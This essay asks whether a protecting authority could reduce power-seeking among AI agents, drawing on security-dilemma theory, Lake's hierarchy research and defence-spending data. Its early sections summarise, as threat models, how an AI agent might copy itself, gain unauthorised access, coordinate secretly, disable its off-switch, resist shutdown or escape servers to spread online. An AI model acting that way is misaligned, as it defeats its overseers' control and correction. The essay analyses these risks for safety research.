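# Legitimate Authority as a Restraint on Power-Seeking among AI Agents

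## Why actors without a protector accumulate power

Authority is legitimate when those under it accept its right to command. Some states accept a stronger state's authority in return for protection, and they tend to spend less on their own defence. Researchers have begun to ask whether institutions could offer a comparable exchange to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps to carry out a task, often alongside other such systems. The question has become practical because, by late 2026, these agents commonly work in large teams. The concern is power-seeking, which means gathering resources, access or influence that would serve many different goals. Understanding what a protector could do about it requires knowing why actors without one seek power.

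### Two states that only want to survive

Two neighbouring states can end up in an arms race even if each is content with what it has. Both would most like neither to arm, so that they could spend the money on something else. But neither knows what the other intends, and the worst outcome for either is to be unarmed next to an armed neighbour. So each buys some weapons as a precaution. Each then sees the other buying weapons, as a state planning an attack would, and buys more. Both end up poorer and less safe than they began, although neither wanted to attack.

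In 1903, a British officer considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Robert Jervis (1978) quotes his memorandum in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a line, and Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money but be in no worse a position than before. The officer concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice. Jervis points out that the officer never considered the case in which neither side built.

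Political scientists call the setting of both stories anarchy, meaning that no authority exists above the actors. The word does not imply disorder. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago tells his students that it means "no centralized authority, no night watchman or ultimate arbiter", according to a profile on the website of CNAS (2012), an American think tank. An actor in anarchy must rely on self-help, which means protecting itself because nobody else will.

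The security dilemma is a trap in which one actor's defensive preparations make others less safe, so they prepare too. Jervis contrasts it with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain could not defend itself at sea without threatening other countries, because any navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid their coasts or cut off their colonies.

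Jervis analyses the dilemma with simple games, and a little algebra shows what drives it. Let *a* be the value to an actor when both sides hold back, *b* when it arms and the other does not, *c* when both arm, and *d* when it holds back and the other arms. In the game that fits the two contented states, *a* is the best outcome, then *b*, then *c*, and *d* is the worst. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. Suppose an actor thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then the better choice only if

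*p* > (*c* − *d*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)]

With the invented values *a* = 10, *b* = 8, *c* = 5 and *d* = −13, the threshold is 0.9. Each side must be more than 90% sure that the other will show restraint before restraint is the better choice, even though both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If someone guarantees to cover most of the loss from being caught unarmed, so that *d* rises to 3, the threshold drops to 0.5, although neither side has become kinder or easier to read.

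Jervis, too, sees the fear of being exploited as the strongest driver of the dilemma. One of his examples is a scheme then under discussion for Rhodesia, which would have guaranteed white residents a fair price for their property if they left the country. He expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay, because nobody would need to rush to leave before others did. In another example, Japan pushed into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly to secure materials it lacked. Jervis argues that this motive for control would disappear if an international authority could guarantee access. In both cases he is predicting what a guarantee would do rather than reporting the results of one that was tried.

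If exploiting the other side yields more than mutual restraint (*b* > *a*), the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, restraint is then never the better choice, however much the actors trust each other. Insurance against loss is not enough, and someone must also remove the gain from cheating. Jervis observes that each actor would willingly give up its own power to cheat if the others lost theirs as well, which is an argument for government.

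Anarchy is also more dangerous for actors that are easier to destroy. Jervis repeats Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A large state can wait to see what its rivals do, while a small one may have to act on the first ambiguous sign. An AI agent that one successful intrusion could erase is in the small state's position, or a worse one, unless someone keeps a copy of it.

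### How much power is enough

Structural realists attribute states' pursuit of power to the lack of an authority above them, whereas older realists blamed human nature. Structural realists agree that states in anarchy must look after themselves, but disagree about when a state should stop accumulating power.

Kenneth Waltz, the leading defensive realist, thought states should stop accumulating power fairly soon. His *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* argues that both too little and too much power are risky, because weakness may invite an attack, while great strength may prompt other states to arm and join forces against the strongest. Sensible leaders therefore want "an appropriate amount" of power. Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, holds that a state does well to gain as much power as it can and, under the right circumstances, to pursue hegemony, the domination of its surroundings.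 *The Best Defense*, a review of his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* in The National Interest, borrows terms from the economist Herbert Simon to describe the difference. Defensive realists think that states "satisfice", or settle for enough, while offensive realists think that they maximise. Mearsheimer still held his view in a 2026 article, summarised in India's World's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, where he wrote that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

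History partly supports both Waltz and Mearsheimer. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions, and coalitions of other powers defeated all four, much as Waltz would have warned. But Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, points to Bismarck, who started three wars between 1864 and 1870 and created a German state stronger than the Prussia he began with. Expansion sometimes makes a state stronger, and a state considering it can't always tell in advance whether it will.

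The disagreement between Waltz and Mearsheimer affects what a protector would have to offer. In Waltz's theory, a state can arm less once a guarantee makes it reasonably safe, but in Mearsheimer's it has a reason to keep arming, because nobody can promise that the protector will still be friendly in ten years.

Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, held that shared ideas shape the interests of states. He rejected the premise, common to both schools, that self-help follows from anarchy. He argued that states learned to treat one another as threats and could learn to see security as something they hold in common. His objection may apply more strongly to AI agents than to states, because developers shape an agent's dispositions far more directly than anyone shapes a country's, but this depends on developers getting those dispositions right.

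### Three sources of power-seeking in AI agents

An AI agent among other agents may also face a security dilemma. It may gather power for reasons unrelated to danger as well. All these motives need to be distinguished because a protector would not affect them in the same way.

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2025 textbook by Dan Hendrycks, gives examples of how an AI system might seek power. It might acquire money or computing power, copy itself onto new machines, gain unauthorised access, coordinate secretly with other AI systems, or resist attempts to monitor it or switch it off. In the simplest case, an agent does these things because its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, has told it to do whatever it takes to make money. The harder cases are those in which an agent seeks power without any such instruction.

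One source of power-seeking is fear of other agents. "Fear" here doesn't imply emotion. It means the agent plans for the chance that others will damage it or block its work, and builds up strength in advance, as the states do in the two-state example.

Another reason to accumulate power is that money, information and continued operation help with almost any goal. Agents with very different goals may therefore converge on acquiring these resources, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Hendrycks gives the example of a robot whose task is to make coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it might disable its own off-switch, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, and they learned, without instruction, to move objects into barricades and to keep opponents from using them. The experiment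 shows that agents can discover useful means, but it is weak evidence that they seek power more generally, since building a barricade was a direct way to win the game.

Hendrycks himself is wary of the argument from usefulness. If power means the ability to achieve many goals, then of course power helps to achieve goals, and the statement is close to a tautology. Whether *seeking* power is rational is another matter, and often it isn't:

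- It takes too long. A robot that must fetch a carton of milk quickly would benefit from political influence, but it will get the milk sooner by going to the shop. Somebody who hates traffic could run for president in order to have a motorcade, or could avoid driving at rush hour.
- Others retaliate. A community of agents may join forces against any member that grabs too much, as states do, and cooperation often brings more than grabbing would.
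- The agent's values may forbid the necessary means. Developers can also train agents to refuse actions that would leave them with too much power, though not with perfect reliability.
- Sometimes the goal calls for giving power up. An AI system guarding a database might detect an intruder and shut down the server it runs on, itself included, trusting its operators to understand why and restart it.

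These are good reasons to doubt that every capable agent will hoard resources. They are weaker for long, open-ended tasks, where acquiring power takes little time compared with the time available to use it. Retaliation also restrains agents less than it seems to. A balance of power may stop any one agent from dominating the rest, but only if the others keep enough strength to resist, so many agents can still be accumulating resources even when none dominates.

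The remaining source is selection, which requires neither fear nor calculation. Agents that preserve themselves and spread replace those that don't. Their operators are under similar pressure. Hendrycks expects that companies and militaries that decline to use power-seeking AI could lose ground to competitors that use it, and may adopt it for that reason alone.

Waltz built his theory of states on the same mechanism. As Mearsheimer shows, Waltz did not assume that states act rationally, though many realists do, and so does Hendrycks's summary of the school. He thought that states often behave foolishly, and he relied on a process in which those that follow successful practices rise while the others "fall by the wayside". Mearsheimer counts this as a weakness, because if states are so often foolish, the theory can't predict what any particular state will do. For AI agents it is a reason for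 concern, because an argument from selection, unlike one that depends on rational agents, still holds if the agents turn out to be erratic, provided that the competition is real and that what wins gets copied.

### When the comparison with states holds

Hendrycks turns structural realism into a set of conditions under which an AI agent's surroundings would push it to compete for power. Two of them carry most of the weight:

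- The agent aims to preserve itself.
- No higher authority protects it.

He adds three lesser ones:

- Others can harm the agent, for example by hacking it.
- The agent is rational and has long-term goals.
- The agent cannot be certain what other agents intend, and agents cannot credibly promise to remain peaceful.

He argues that when all five hold, AI systems are in much the same position as nations that seek power for their own security. He grants that all five may not always hold.

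The self-preservation condition is the most doubtful. Structural realists assume that states put survival above every other goal, whereas instrumental convergence implies only that survival is a useful means to an agent's other goals. An agent that values survival only as a means should give it up when staying alive would hinder its task more than help it, as the AI system that shuts down its own server does. AI agents would put survival first, as states are assumed to, only if selection had acted on them for some time or a developer had made survival a goal in itself.

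Hendrycks describes four situations in which an AI system might have no protector. It might operate outside the control of any company or government, with no rights and nobody responsible for its safety. It might be involved in crime, where asking the authorities for help would put it at risk, so it would have to protect itself as a crime syndicate does. Its surroundings might collapse because a competitor destroys the company that runs it, or because a war or a lethal pandemic destabilises society. It might then escape from human-controlled servers and spread across the internet, where it would again have no protector. Finally, it might advise political leaders or help to run armed forces, and seek power for the same reasons that states do.

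The military case differs from the others because the state is the actor without a protector, and the AI system that helps run its army would gather power on its behalf. The system itself may already be very well protected, so protecting it better would change nothing. In the criminal case, a protector exists, but the agent has to hide from it. Only the stray agent and the agent whose operator has collapsed lack a protector in the plain sense that a state does.

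Hendrycks lists several ways to weaken the pressure, most of which don't require a ruler. Research on transparency could let AI systems verify one another's intentions, and research on control could let them commit credibly to not attacking. Better shared defences, such as those against cyberattacks and biological weapons, would make a bid for dominance less likely to succeed. Jervis similarly found that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when each side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

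But he also remarks that agents who entrust their defence to a powerful central authority have less reason to seek power. Citizens with a reliable police force mostly leave their protection to the government, while great powers build armies because they have no protector. He offers this contrast as an illustration and does not test it. The proposal for an "AI Leviathan", a common authority over AI agents, rests on much the same idea, and David Lake's theory of authority between states makes it more precise. Waltz would have been suspicious of it, because he thought that a threatened state should balance against a stronger power rather than join it and help a dangerous partner to grow. Accepting a protector carries a similar risk, and the best way to find out whether the risk is worth taking is to study states that have accepted one.

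## How states exchange autonomy for protection

One state can have authority over another even without a world government. The political scientist David Lake thinks most scholars of international relations miss this. In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake (2009) accepts that the international system as a whole is anarchic, but calls it a fallacy to infer that every relation within it is anarchic too.

### Authority that no law confers

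For Lake, a ruler's right to command implies that its subjects have a duty to obey and that it may punish those who don't.

Scholars of international relations usually hold a formal-legal view of authority, in which an existing law confers the right to command. Lake's example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, an actor who became governor of California by winning a recall election. The office and its powers existed before he took office. Since no such law stands above states, the formal-legal view rules out authority between them by definition, whatever states actually do.

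Lake proposes relational authority instead, which a ruler earns by supplying order. The idea comes from social contract theories of the state and from anthropologists' work on emerging societies, where no constitution appointed the rulers. Lake defines order as security against violence, property that is not open to endless challenge, and a reasonable expectation that others will keep their promises. If the order is valuable enough, the governed comply with the demands the ruler must make to maintain it and come to see those demands as rightful.

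Between states, the dominant state deters attackers, restrains quarrelling neighbours and enforces rules of trade. The subordinate state gives up some control over its own policy and accepts that the dominant state is entitled to make certain demands. A simple inequality, which is not Lake's, helps to show what holds the bargain together. Let *v* be what the protector's order is worth to the subordinate, *k* the cost of complying with its demands, and *s* the value of going it alone. The subordinate does well to accept the protector's authority as long as

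*v* − *k* ≥ *s*

*v* falls if the protector stops defending its subordinates, and *k* rises if it demands too much. Either change can end the bargain. So can a subordinate that stops complying, because the protector then has no reason to keep providing order. Lake calls authority an equilibrium because it lasts only while both sides keep to the bargain.

In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) expects four kinds of behaviour to follow from this exchange. Subordinate states should spend less on defence, and Lake reports that they do. They should trade more freely, above all with other subordinates of the same protector, since they share the same rules and the protector can help settle disputes. Dominant states should aid their subordinates in a crisis more often than they aid other states. Finally, subordinates should follow the dominant state into its wars. Nearly every Latin American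 state followed the United States into both world wars, although few contributed much to the fighting.

Lake reads those declarations of war as costly signs of respect for authority, but a government might also declare war to stay on good terms with a powerful neighbour. Similarly, the inequality can explain why obeying is in a state's interest, though a state can obey out of interest without thinking it has a duty to. Lake's theory also needs the exchange to create that duty.

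Dominant states deliberately avoid promising to protect their subordinates in every case, because a subordinate that could always count on rescue might start quarrels and leave the protector to finish them. But dominant states have to rescue subordinates often enough for the arrangement to look worthwhile on average.

### From diplomacy to empire

Authority between states is rarely total. A state might accept an order not to ally with its protector's rivals, for instance, but reject an order to fight in its protector's war. Lake imagines a subordinate's possible actions numbered from 1 to *n*. The dominant state may have the right to regulate actions 1 to 5, while the subordinate decides the rest. If the dominant state later gains the right to regulate actions 6 to 8, the hierarchy between them has grown.

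The scale measures how many matters the dominant state may rightfully decide, not how strong it is. At the bottom, neither state can command the other, and they deal through diplomacy and ordinary market exchange. In a sphere of influence, the dominant state forbids its subordinates to ally with other great powers. In a protectorate, it regulates a wide range of their security policy, and in an economic dependency it has similar control over their economic policy. In an empire, it controls a wide range of both.

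Nobody can directly count the commands that a state would accept as rightful, so Lake uses substitutes, which he has only for the United States between 1950 and 2000. For security, he uses the number of American troops in a country relative to its population, and the country's lack of independent allies. He scores this lack of allies as 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the number of allies that the country does not share with the United States. An American ally with no outside allies scores 1, an ally with three scores 0.25, and a country with no American alliance scores zero. The alliance score therefore misses states that the United States protects without a treaty, such as Israel and Saudi Arabia. For economics, he uses how tightly a country ties its currency to the dollar, and how far its trade with the United States, as a share of its economy, exceeds its trade with the other permanent members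 of the UN Security Council. In 1995, Panama ranked highest for security and Canada for economics.

All four indicators show how exposed a country is to American influence. Lake infers authority from that influence if the country builds the foreign troops into its own defence plans, or goes for decades without looking for other allies and trading partners, because he takes this as tacit acceptance. But a country with no realistic alternatives would behave in the same way.

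### Why protectors acquire whole regions

American hierarchy over other states clusters geographically. It was strong in the Americas throughout the half-century Lake measured, spread to Western Europe and parts of East Asia after the Second World War, and was nearly absent from South Asia and southern Africa. Lake argues that it clusters because order in one state spills over to its neighbours, protecting several states in a region brings economies of scale, and subordinate states help legitimise enforcement against one another.

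The founding of NATO shows how spillovers work. After the Second World War, the United States occupied West Germany and protected it from the Soviet Union. This also protected West Germany's neighbours, both from a Soviet advance and from a future German attempt at revenge, without their having to accept American authority in return. American leaders were reluctant to commit themselves to the rest of the continent, largely because they feared the Europeans would free ride, letting Americans pay for defence while spending their own money elsewhere.

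American and European leaders agreed to a conditional collective commitment. Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty called for "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". Europeans took this as a promise of American weapons and money, while Americans understood it to mean that Europeans would do their share. NATO later set up an Annual Review in which members had to explain publicly why they had missed their defence targets. The United States also gained authority. The alliance's supreme commander in Europe was always an American general who reported to the president, and a 1949 law required countries that received military aid to grant American forces facilities and operating rights.

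Two features of this history do not quite fit a simple trade of autonomy for protection. First, the protector wanted its subordinates to arm under its command rather than disarm, and it wrote self-help into the treaty, so the two sides had to keep negotiating any saving on defence. Second, the Americans used the prospect of German rearmament as leverage, and made clear that they would go ahead with it alone if they had to. Offering Europe security against Germany while threatening to rearm Germany is closer to pressure than to a contract between willing parties.

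Protection has economies of scale. A protector must pay for ships, aircraft and bases before it can defend anyone in a distant region. Once it has them, defending a second country costs much less than defending the first, so the protector can offer more order or ask each subordinate for less autonomy. These savings have geographic limits, since a base in Central America is of little use in Northeast Asia. Bases that protect countries can also be used to coerce them, as Lake's own example of Panama shows. From there, the United States trained and resupplied rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and in 1989 it overthrew and seized Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega.

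Lake thinks the legitimacy a ruler gets from its other subordinates may matter most. A ruler can punish a rule-breaker because everyone else accepts its right to do so, and he argues that the same is true in groups of states. When the United States sent troops into the Dominican Republic in 1965, the Organization of American States (OAS) created an Inter-American Peace Force within days, and several weeks later the operation was under Brazilian command. The Latin American contingent was always less than 14% the size of the American one, so its value was mostly symbolic. In 1964 the OAS also voted for mandatory sanctions against Cuba, which had rejected American leadership.

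The Cuban case shows a difficulty with Lake's argument that a dominant state can keep its authority over a country even if most of that country's people reject it, provided that enough of the country's neighbours still approve. Domestic law binds dissenters in much the same way. But the neighbours' approval is good evidence of authority only if they gave it freely, and Lake describes the OAS as largely an instrument of the United States.

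The regional pattern gives his theory some support. North America and Western Europe, where American hierarchy was strongest, had the most peaceful relations between states. In South Asia, southern Africa and the Middle East, where it was weak, governments continued to fear war. Argentina and Brazil learned to regulate their rivalry under American protection, while India and Pakistan, without a comparable protector, did not. The main exception is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which developed into a security organisation only after the United States had left Vietnam and largely withdrawn from the region.

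Lake describes these findings as correlation rather than causation. When he adds controls for region to his models of how states behave, the effects of hierarchy usually lose statistical significance, because hierarchy and region overlap too closely for him to separate. He also counts Russia's dominance over its post-Soviet neighbours as consistent with his argument, without showing that the neighbours considered it rightful. If a region can be orderly because its members fear the strongest state, order is weak evidence of authority.

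### Coercion, identity and rank

Lake's theory is one of several attempts to explain why states defer to others. Duck of Minerva's *After Anarchy?* (2025), a post on a political science blog, describes a field split between research on legitimate authority and research on structures of inequality, and many real hierarchies contain both. The earlier inequality shows why they are hard to tell apart. Suppose the dominant state will punish any subordinate that tries to leave, and let *x* be the cost of that punishment. The subordinate now complies as long as

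*v* − *k* ≥ *s* − *x*

If *x* is large enough, the state will comply even if the protector's order is worth nothing to it. An observer who sees only the compliance can't tell whether *v* or *x* caused it.

The relation between the Soviet Union and East Germany looks like a case of large *x*. Alexander Wendt and Daniel Friedheim's *Hierarchy under anarchy* (1995) treats it as an informal empire, in which states are formally equal but one dominates the other. Wendt and Friedheim agree with Lake that authority can exist between sovereign states. They describe sovereignty itself as a set of rights that others confer by recognising them, and note that ruling by sheer force is usually harder than exercising recognised rights. They disagree with contract theorists about where the subordinate's interests come from. A contract theorist takes those interests as given and asks whether the bargain serves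 them. Wendt and Friedheim argue that authority across borders also helps to create a state's interests and identity, and they conclude that the East German case supports this.

If they are right, a protector can raise *v* by changing what its subordinate wants. A government that owed its survival to Soviet backing had strong reasons to value Soviet protection, so its approval is weak evidence that the arrangement was good for East Germans. Lake's security indicators would not reveal this problem. East Germany hosted several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers and had no allies outside the Soviet bloc, so a Soviet version of his index would presumably have placed it near the top, just as the American version gives high scores to close American allies. The United States also shaped its subordinates' interests. By Lake's own account, the American occupation of West Germany built a new social order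 that supported democracy. The West German case fits his contract theory better mainly because West Germans could later vote on the results.

David Kang, of the University of Southern California, explains deference by status, meaning a state's rank in prestige and honour. His cases come from East Asia before Western colonial powers arrived. Under the tribute system, Korea, Vietnam and, at times, Japan received formal recognition from China and sent missions to Beijing with symbolic gifts. These states accepted a lower rank than China's but otherwise ran their own affairs. In *East Asian International Relations*, Kang stresses how seldom they and China fought one another. He counts Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 as the only war between China, Korea and Japan in more than six centuries. Over the same period, China fought constantly with the nomads on its northern and western frontiers, who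 did not share its Confucian ideas.

Kang (2013), in *International Relations Theory and East Asian History*, turns this into two hypotheses. If two states agree on their relative status and capabilities, their relationship will be stable even when one is far stronger. If they disagree about status, conflict will be more likely whatever the balance of power. He illustrates the first hypothesis with eighteenth-century border talks between Korea and China's Qing dynasty, drawing on work by the historian Andre Schmid. The Qing did not threaten force. Korean resistance "vanished" when the Qing envoy produced an imperial decree, yet the settlement slightly favoured Korea, and the border held until the dynasty fell in 1911. Kang asks why the decree had such an effect if only power mattered.

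If a protector stops protecting, Lake's theory implies that it should gradually lose its authority, whereas in Kang's the relationship can continue as long as both sides still agree on their ranks. The Japanese invasion of Korea doesn't test this difference, because China sent more than 100,000 soldiers to defend Korea. The tribute system does show that states can defer to a more powerful state without taking many orders from it. China clearly ranked highest but regulated few of its neighbours' actions, which would put those neighbours low on Lake's scale.

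### Telling legitimacy from resignation

Kang challenged sceptics to show that China's neighbours were placating it in public while resenting it in private. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, a political scientist at Notre Dame, takes up the challenge in *'Getting Asia right'* (2023). She argues that nobody can establish a ruler's legitimacy from the ruler's own records. Chinese officials listed almost every foreign mission as a tribute mission, including that of the British envoy Lord Macartney, who did not see his mission that way.

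Evidence from the tributary states is less flattering to China. King Kongmin of Korea agreed to become a tributary of the Ming dynasty in 1370 and that same year ordered a military campaign into territory that the Ming had warned him to leave alone. He also threw away a stone that a Ming envoy had installed to mark Korea's subordinate status. A later king, T'aejong, told his officials to serve the Ming with complete integrity, but also to strengthen fortifications and store supplies. He complained of having to endure the Ming and restrain his anger. Vietnamese monarchs called themselves kings when they wrote to China and emperors at home. China stopped regarding Vietnam as a lost province only after its attempt to annex the country failed in 1428, so the peace that followed may owe as much to Vietnamese armies as to shared beliefs.

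Hui's evidence seriously weakens the claim that China's neighbours accepted its leadership without question. It does not fully answer Kang's example of the border talks, because the Korean kings she quotes lived about three centuries before them, and later kings can come to believe in an arrangement that their dynasty's founders only tolerated. But Manchu armies had invaded Korea and forced its king to submit in 1637, about 75 years before the talks, so their empire hardly needed to repeat the threat.

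Kang acknowledges the general problem, quoting Lake's admission that no "bright line" separates authority from coercion in practice. He also quotes the political scientist Ian Hurd, who replies that the difficulty of proving legitimacy is no excuse for assuming it doesn't exist.

Republican political theory offers a test that requires less guessing about beliefs. A state is dominated if a stronger state can interfere with its choices whenever and however it likes, and if it cannot leave peacefully by its own decision. A hierarchy without domination is more like a power of attorney. The stronger state may use coercion only to pursue a goal that both have agreed on, and the weaker one can withdraw or let the arrangement expire. Cold War Europe had both kinds. American troops left France after it withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966 and told them to go, whereas the Soviet army overthrew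 Hungary's government in 1956 after it announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact.

Lake writes that in North America, by contrast, the United States disciplined subordinates that threatened to leave its informal empire. By the test of peaceful exit, the United States therefore ran different kinds of hierarchy in Europe and the Caribbean, even though nearly all the countries of Western Europe and the Americas had the same score on Lake's alliance measure in 1995. The test is limited because peaceful exit removes *x* from the inequality but leaves *s* unchanged. A state that is free to leave may still stay only because being alone would be worse.

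It also matters whose acceptance an observer looks for. Lake (2009) described a bargain between the dominant state and the citizens of the subordinate one. *Indirect Rule* (Lake 2024) describes a narrower bargain, in which a group inside the subordinate state adopts the dominant state's preferred policies in return for its support. Fordham, a political scientist, points out in a review of the book that this leaves the opposing faction worse off and likely to become hostile to the dominant state. The government of such a country may regard its protector as legitimate while much of the population is merely resigned to it or doesn't accept it at all. Hosting troops and signing treaties are acts of the government, so they are little evidence of what everyone else accepts.

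Better evidence would come from situations where acceptance and resignation lead to different behaviour. If a subordinate accepts a limited authority, we should expect it to obey commands within the agreed range even when the protector is too busy to enforce them, and to object openly to commands outside it. If it is only resigned, we should expect it to test the limits whenever the protector looks weak and to keep preparing to leave, as T'aejong did when he stocked his fortresses while paying tribute to the Ming. A protector that has won only resigned obedience has given its subordinates little reason to disarm.

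## Do protected states arm less?

Between 1950 and 2000, countries under American authority spent a smaller share of their income on defence than other countries did. Lake presented this as the main finding of his 2007 article and concluded that "subordination pays". The correlation remains when his data are re-analysed, but its cause is harder to establish. A state might spend little on arms without accepting anyone's right to command it, because it has no enemies, because others pay for its defence, or because it lost a war to the country that now protects it.

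### What Lake counted

Lake compared countries year by year to see whether those that scored higher on his indicators of hierarchy spent less of their GDP on defence. Two of the indicators concern security and two concern economics.

Lake treats American troops as a sign of authority because they give the United States two kinds of influence over the host country. The troops can draw the host into a war, as when American attacks launched from Saudi Arabia in 1991 made that country a target for Iraq. They can also restrain it. American soldiers near the Korean border committed the United States to defending South Korea, but also protected the North from provocation by the South.

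Panama scored highest in 1995 because it still had US bases and a small population. The indicator is relative to population, so a garrison of a given size raises a small country's score far more than Germany's. Lake set Panama's score to 1 and scaled every other country's score against it.

Lake then added the alliance score and rescaled the total so that Panama, again the highest, scored 1. If Panama also had the top alliance score, as nearly every country in the Americas did, a country with no American troops and no outside allies would score about 0.5.

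On the economic side, Lake placed each country's exchange-rate policy on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, the currency floats freely. The second level is a crawling peg, which lets the currency move against the dollar in small, managed steps, and the third is a fixed rate. At the highest level, the country adopts the dollar or ties its currency to it through a currency board, and so imports American monetary policy. Eleven countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America, were at the highest level in 1995.

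To calculate the trade indicator, Lake takes a country's trade with the United States as a share of GDP, subtracts the total share for the other permanent members of the Security Council, and counts negative results as zero. A country with shares of 40% and 10% would score 30 points before rescaling.

### How large the saving is

*Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online teaching notes on the causes of war and peace, re-analyses Lake's data and publishes the full results. Lake had used a linear model. The chapter uses one that suits defence spending better, since a few countries spend enormous shares of their income and some report nothing at all. Its control variables, similar to Lake's, are income per head, democracy, military capabilities, other alliances and whether the country was in a militarised dispute that year. The model has the form

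defence share of GDP = exp(β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*E* + controls)

where *S* is the security index and *E* the economic one. The estimate of β₁ is −1.46, so moving from no security hierarchy to Panama's level in 1995 multiplies expected spending by e^−1.46, or about 0.23. A country that would otherwise spend 3% of GDP would spend about 0.7%. At an index of 0.5, the rough position of an exclusive ally without American troops, it would spend about 1.4%.

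These savings are large, but the estimate is imprecise. Given the standard error, a full unit of security hierarchy could be associated with a spending cut of anywhere from 38% to 91%. By comparison, being in a militarised dispute roughly doubles spending in the same model.

Economic hierarchy had no detectable effect on military spending (coefficient 0.12, p = 0.61). Lake had found the same, and suggested that he might have measured economic hierarchy badly or that economic subordination might not come with a promise of protection. The second explanation helps his theory. Spending fell only with security ties. If it had fallen with any kind of closeness to the United States, one would suspect that friendly, well-connected countries simply feel less need for armies.

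The security index has two flaws that bias the estimate in opposite directions. Its alliance score omits informal allies such as Israel, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which have spent heavily on defence for much of their history. The index therefore rates some of the world's most heavily armed countries as less protected than they are, which exaggerates how much protection reduces spending. But the United States often stations troops where the danger is greatest, so a host such as South Korea has reason to spend a lot despite its protector. This makes protection appear to reduce spending less than it does. Which error is larger can't be determined from the published estimate.

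### Trade, crises and wars

Lake's 2009 book, *Hierarchy in International Relations*, also tests his theory's predictions about trade, aid in crises and joining wars. Lake reports support for all three predictions, including that aid in a crisis becomes more likely as hierarchy increases. These tests required more than yearly figures for single countries, and the book's *Data* page also has files on pairs of countries, individual crises and coalitions.

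Errors in the defence figures are unlikely to have produced all of these results. But the tests all use the same indicators of hierarchy, so they share those indicators' weaknesses. Friendship without hierarchy would also lead countries to trade with each other, rescue each other and fight on the same side.

If a protector keeps order among its subordinates, they should also start fewer fights. *Rules and Enforcement* extends Lake's data to test this. Countries with little security hierarchy had a predicted chance of up to 8% of starting a militarised dispute in a given year, compared with less than 1% for countries scoring between 2 and 3 on the security hierarchy index. Scores that high are rare (the maximum in 1995 was Panama's 1), so the lower estimate depends on few cases. Economic hierarchy again made no clear difference.

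Other researchers have linked hierarchy to peace without using Lake's index. In *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes*, Patrick McDonald (2015) argued that the peace among democracies since the First World War results mostly from settlements imposed by great powers. These settlements foster both peace and similar kinds of government within each great power's order. This complicates the spending estimates, because if a protector helps make its subordinates democratic, a model that controls for democracy removes part of the protector's effect on spending.

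Kyle Beardsley and colleagues instead measured hierarchy from trade networks in *Hierarchy and the Provision of Order in International Politics* (2020). They found that states in the same arms-trading community fight each other less, particularly where a strong supplier can threaten to withhold weapons. Such a threat works whether or not the buyers think the supplier has a right to make it.

### Rival explanations for the same saving

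Countries can save on defence in several ways, and a simplified equation shows how they differ. Let *N* be the amount of protection a state needs, *G* the amount someone else provides, and *L* the most it is allowed to spend. Its own defence spending *D* is then

*D* = min(*L*, max(0, *N* − *G*))

Suppose *N* is 4% of GDP and nobody helps or hinders the state, so it spends 4%. Its spending falls to 1% if a protector supplies security worth 3%, if its enemies become much less dangerous and *N* drops to 1%, or if a stronger state forbids it to spend more than 1%. An observer who sees only the 1% can't tell which happened. Legitimacy doesn't appear in the equation. It could matter indirectly, for instance by making the state more confident that *G* will arrive when needed, but spending figures alone can't show that.

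The political scientist Paul MacDonald challenged Lake's article, and the two debated the role of hierarchy in the same journal in the spring of 2008. A year later, Lake reported that the effects of hierarchy usually lose statistical significance once he controls for region. With such controls, the analysis compares Honduras with Guatemala rather than with India. Neighbours tend to have similar levels of hierarchy, so there is little variation left from which to estimate its effects.

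The loss of the effect means that most of the evidence consists of differences between regions, and Lake divides the world into only eight. This does not disprove the effect, but thousands of country-years are much weaker evidence if they amount to eight comparisons, because regions also differ in their wars, borders and politics. Latin America, for example, has had few wars between states for a long time, so its governments might have kept small armies even without American protection. In that case, the saving comes from a lower *N*.

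Free riding is harder to separate from Lake's theory, because it involves the same protector and the same guarantee. Both are forms of substitution, in which a state relies on a protector's guarantee instead of building up its own power. But Lake's subordinate obeys the protector in return, whereas a free rider gives nothing, like West Germany's neighbours before NATO. Telling them apart would require checking whether the protected state obeys when doing so requires a sacrifice, including when the protector tells it to spend more.

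The effect of coercion is clearest in Panama, which ranked first on Lake's security index in 1995. The United States overthrew Panama's ruler in 1989. According to IndexMundi, the government of President Guillermo Endara abolished the army in February 1990, and the National Assembly approved a constitutional amendment prohibiting a standing army in October 1994. Panama therefore had no army to spend money on in 1995, and its low *L* looks like a result of the invasion.

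Panama did not rebuild its army after American forces left. The last American bases passed to Panama by the end of 1999, according to The World Factbook, and its military spending in 2017 was still only 0.7% of GDP. American garrisons can't have kept spending low by then, so the original cause of disarmament need not be what sustains it decades later. Perhaps Panamanians still counted on American help, saw no enemy that called for an army, or had come to prefer life without one after a military dictatorship.

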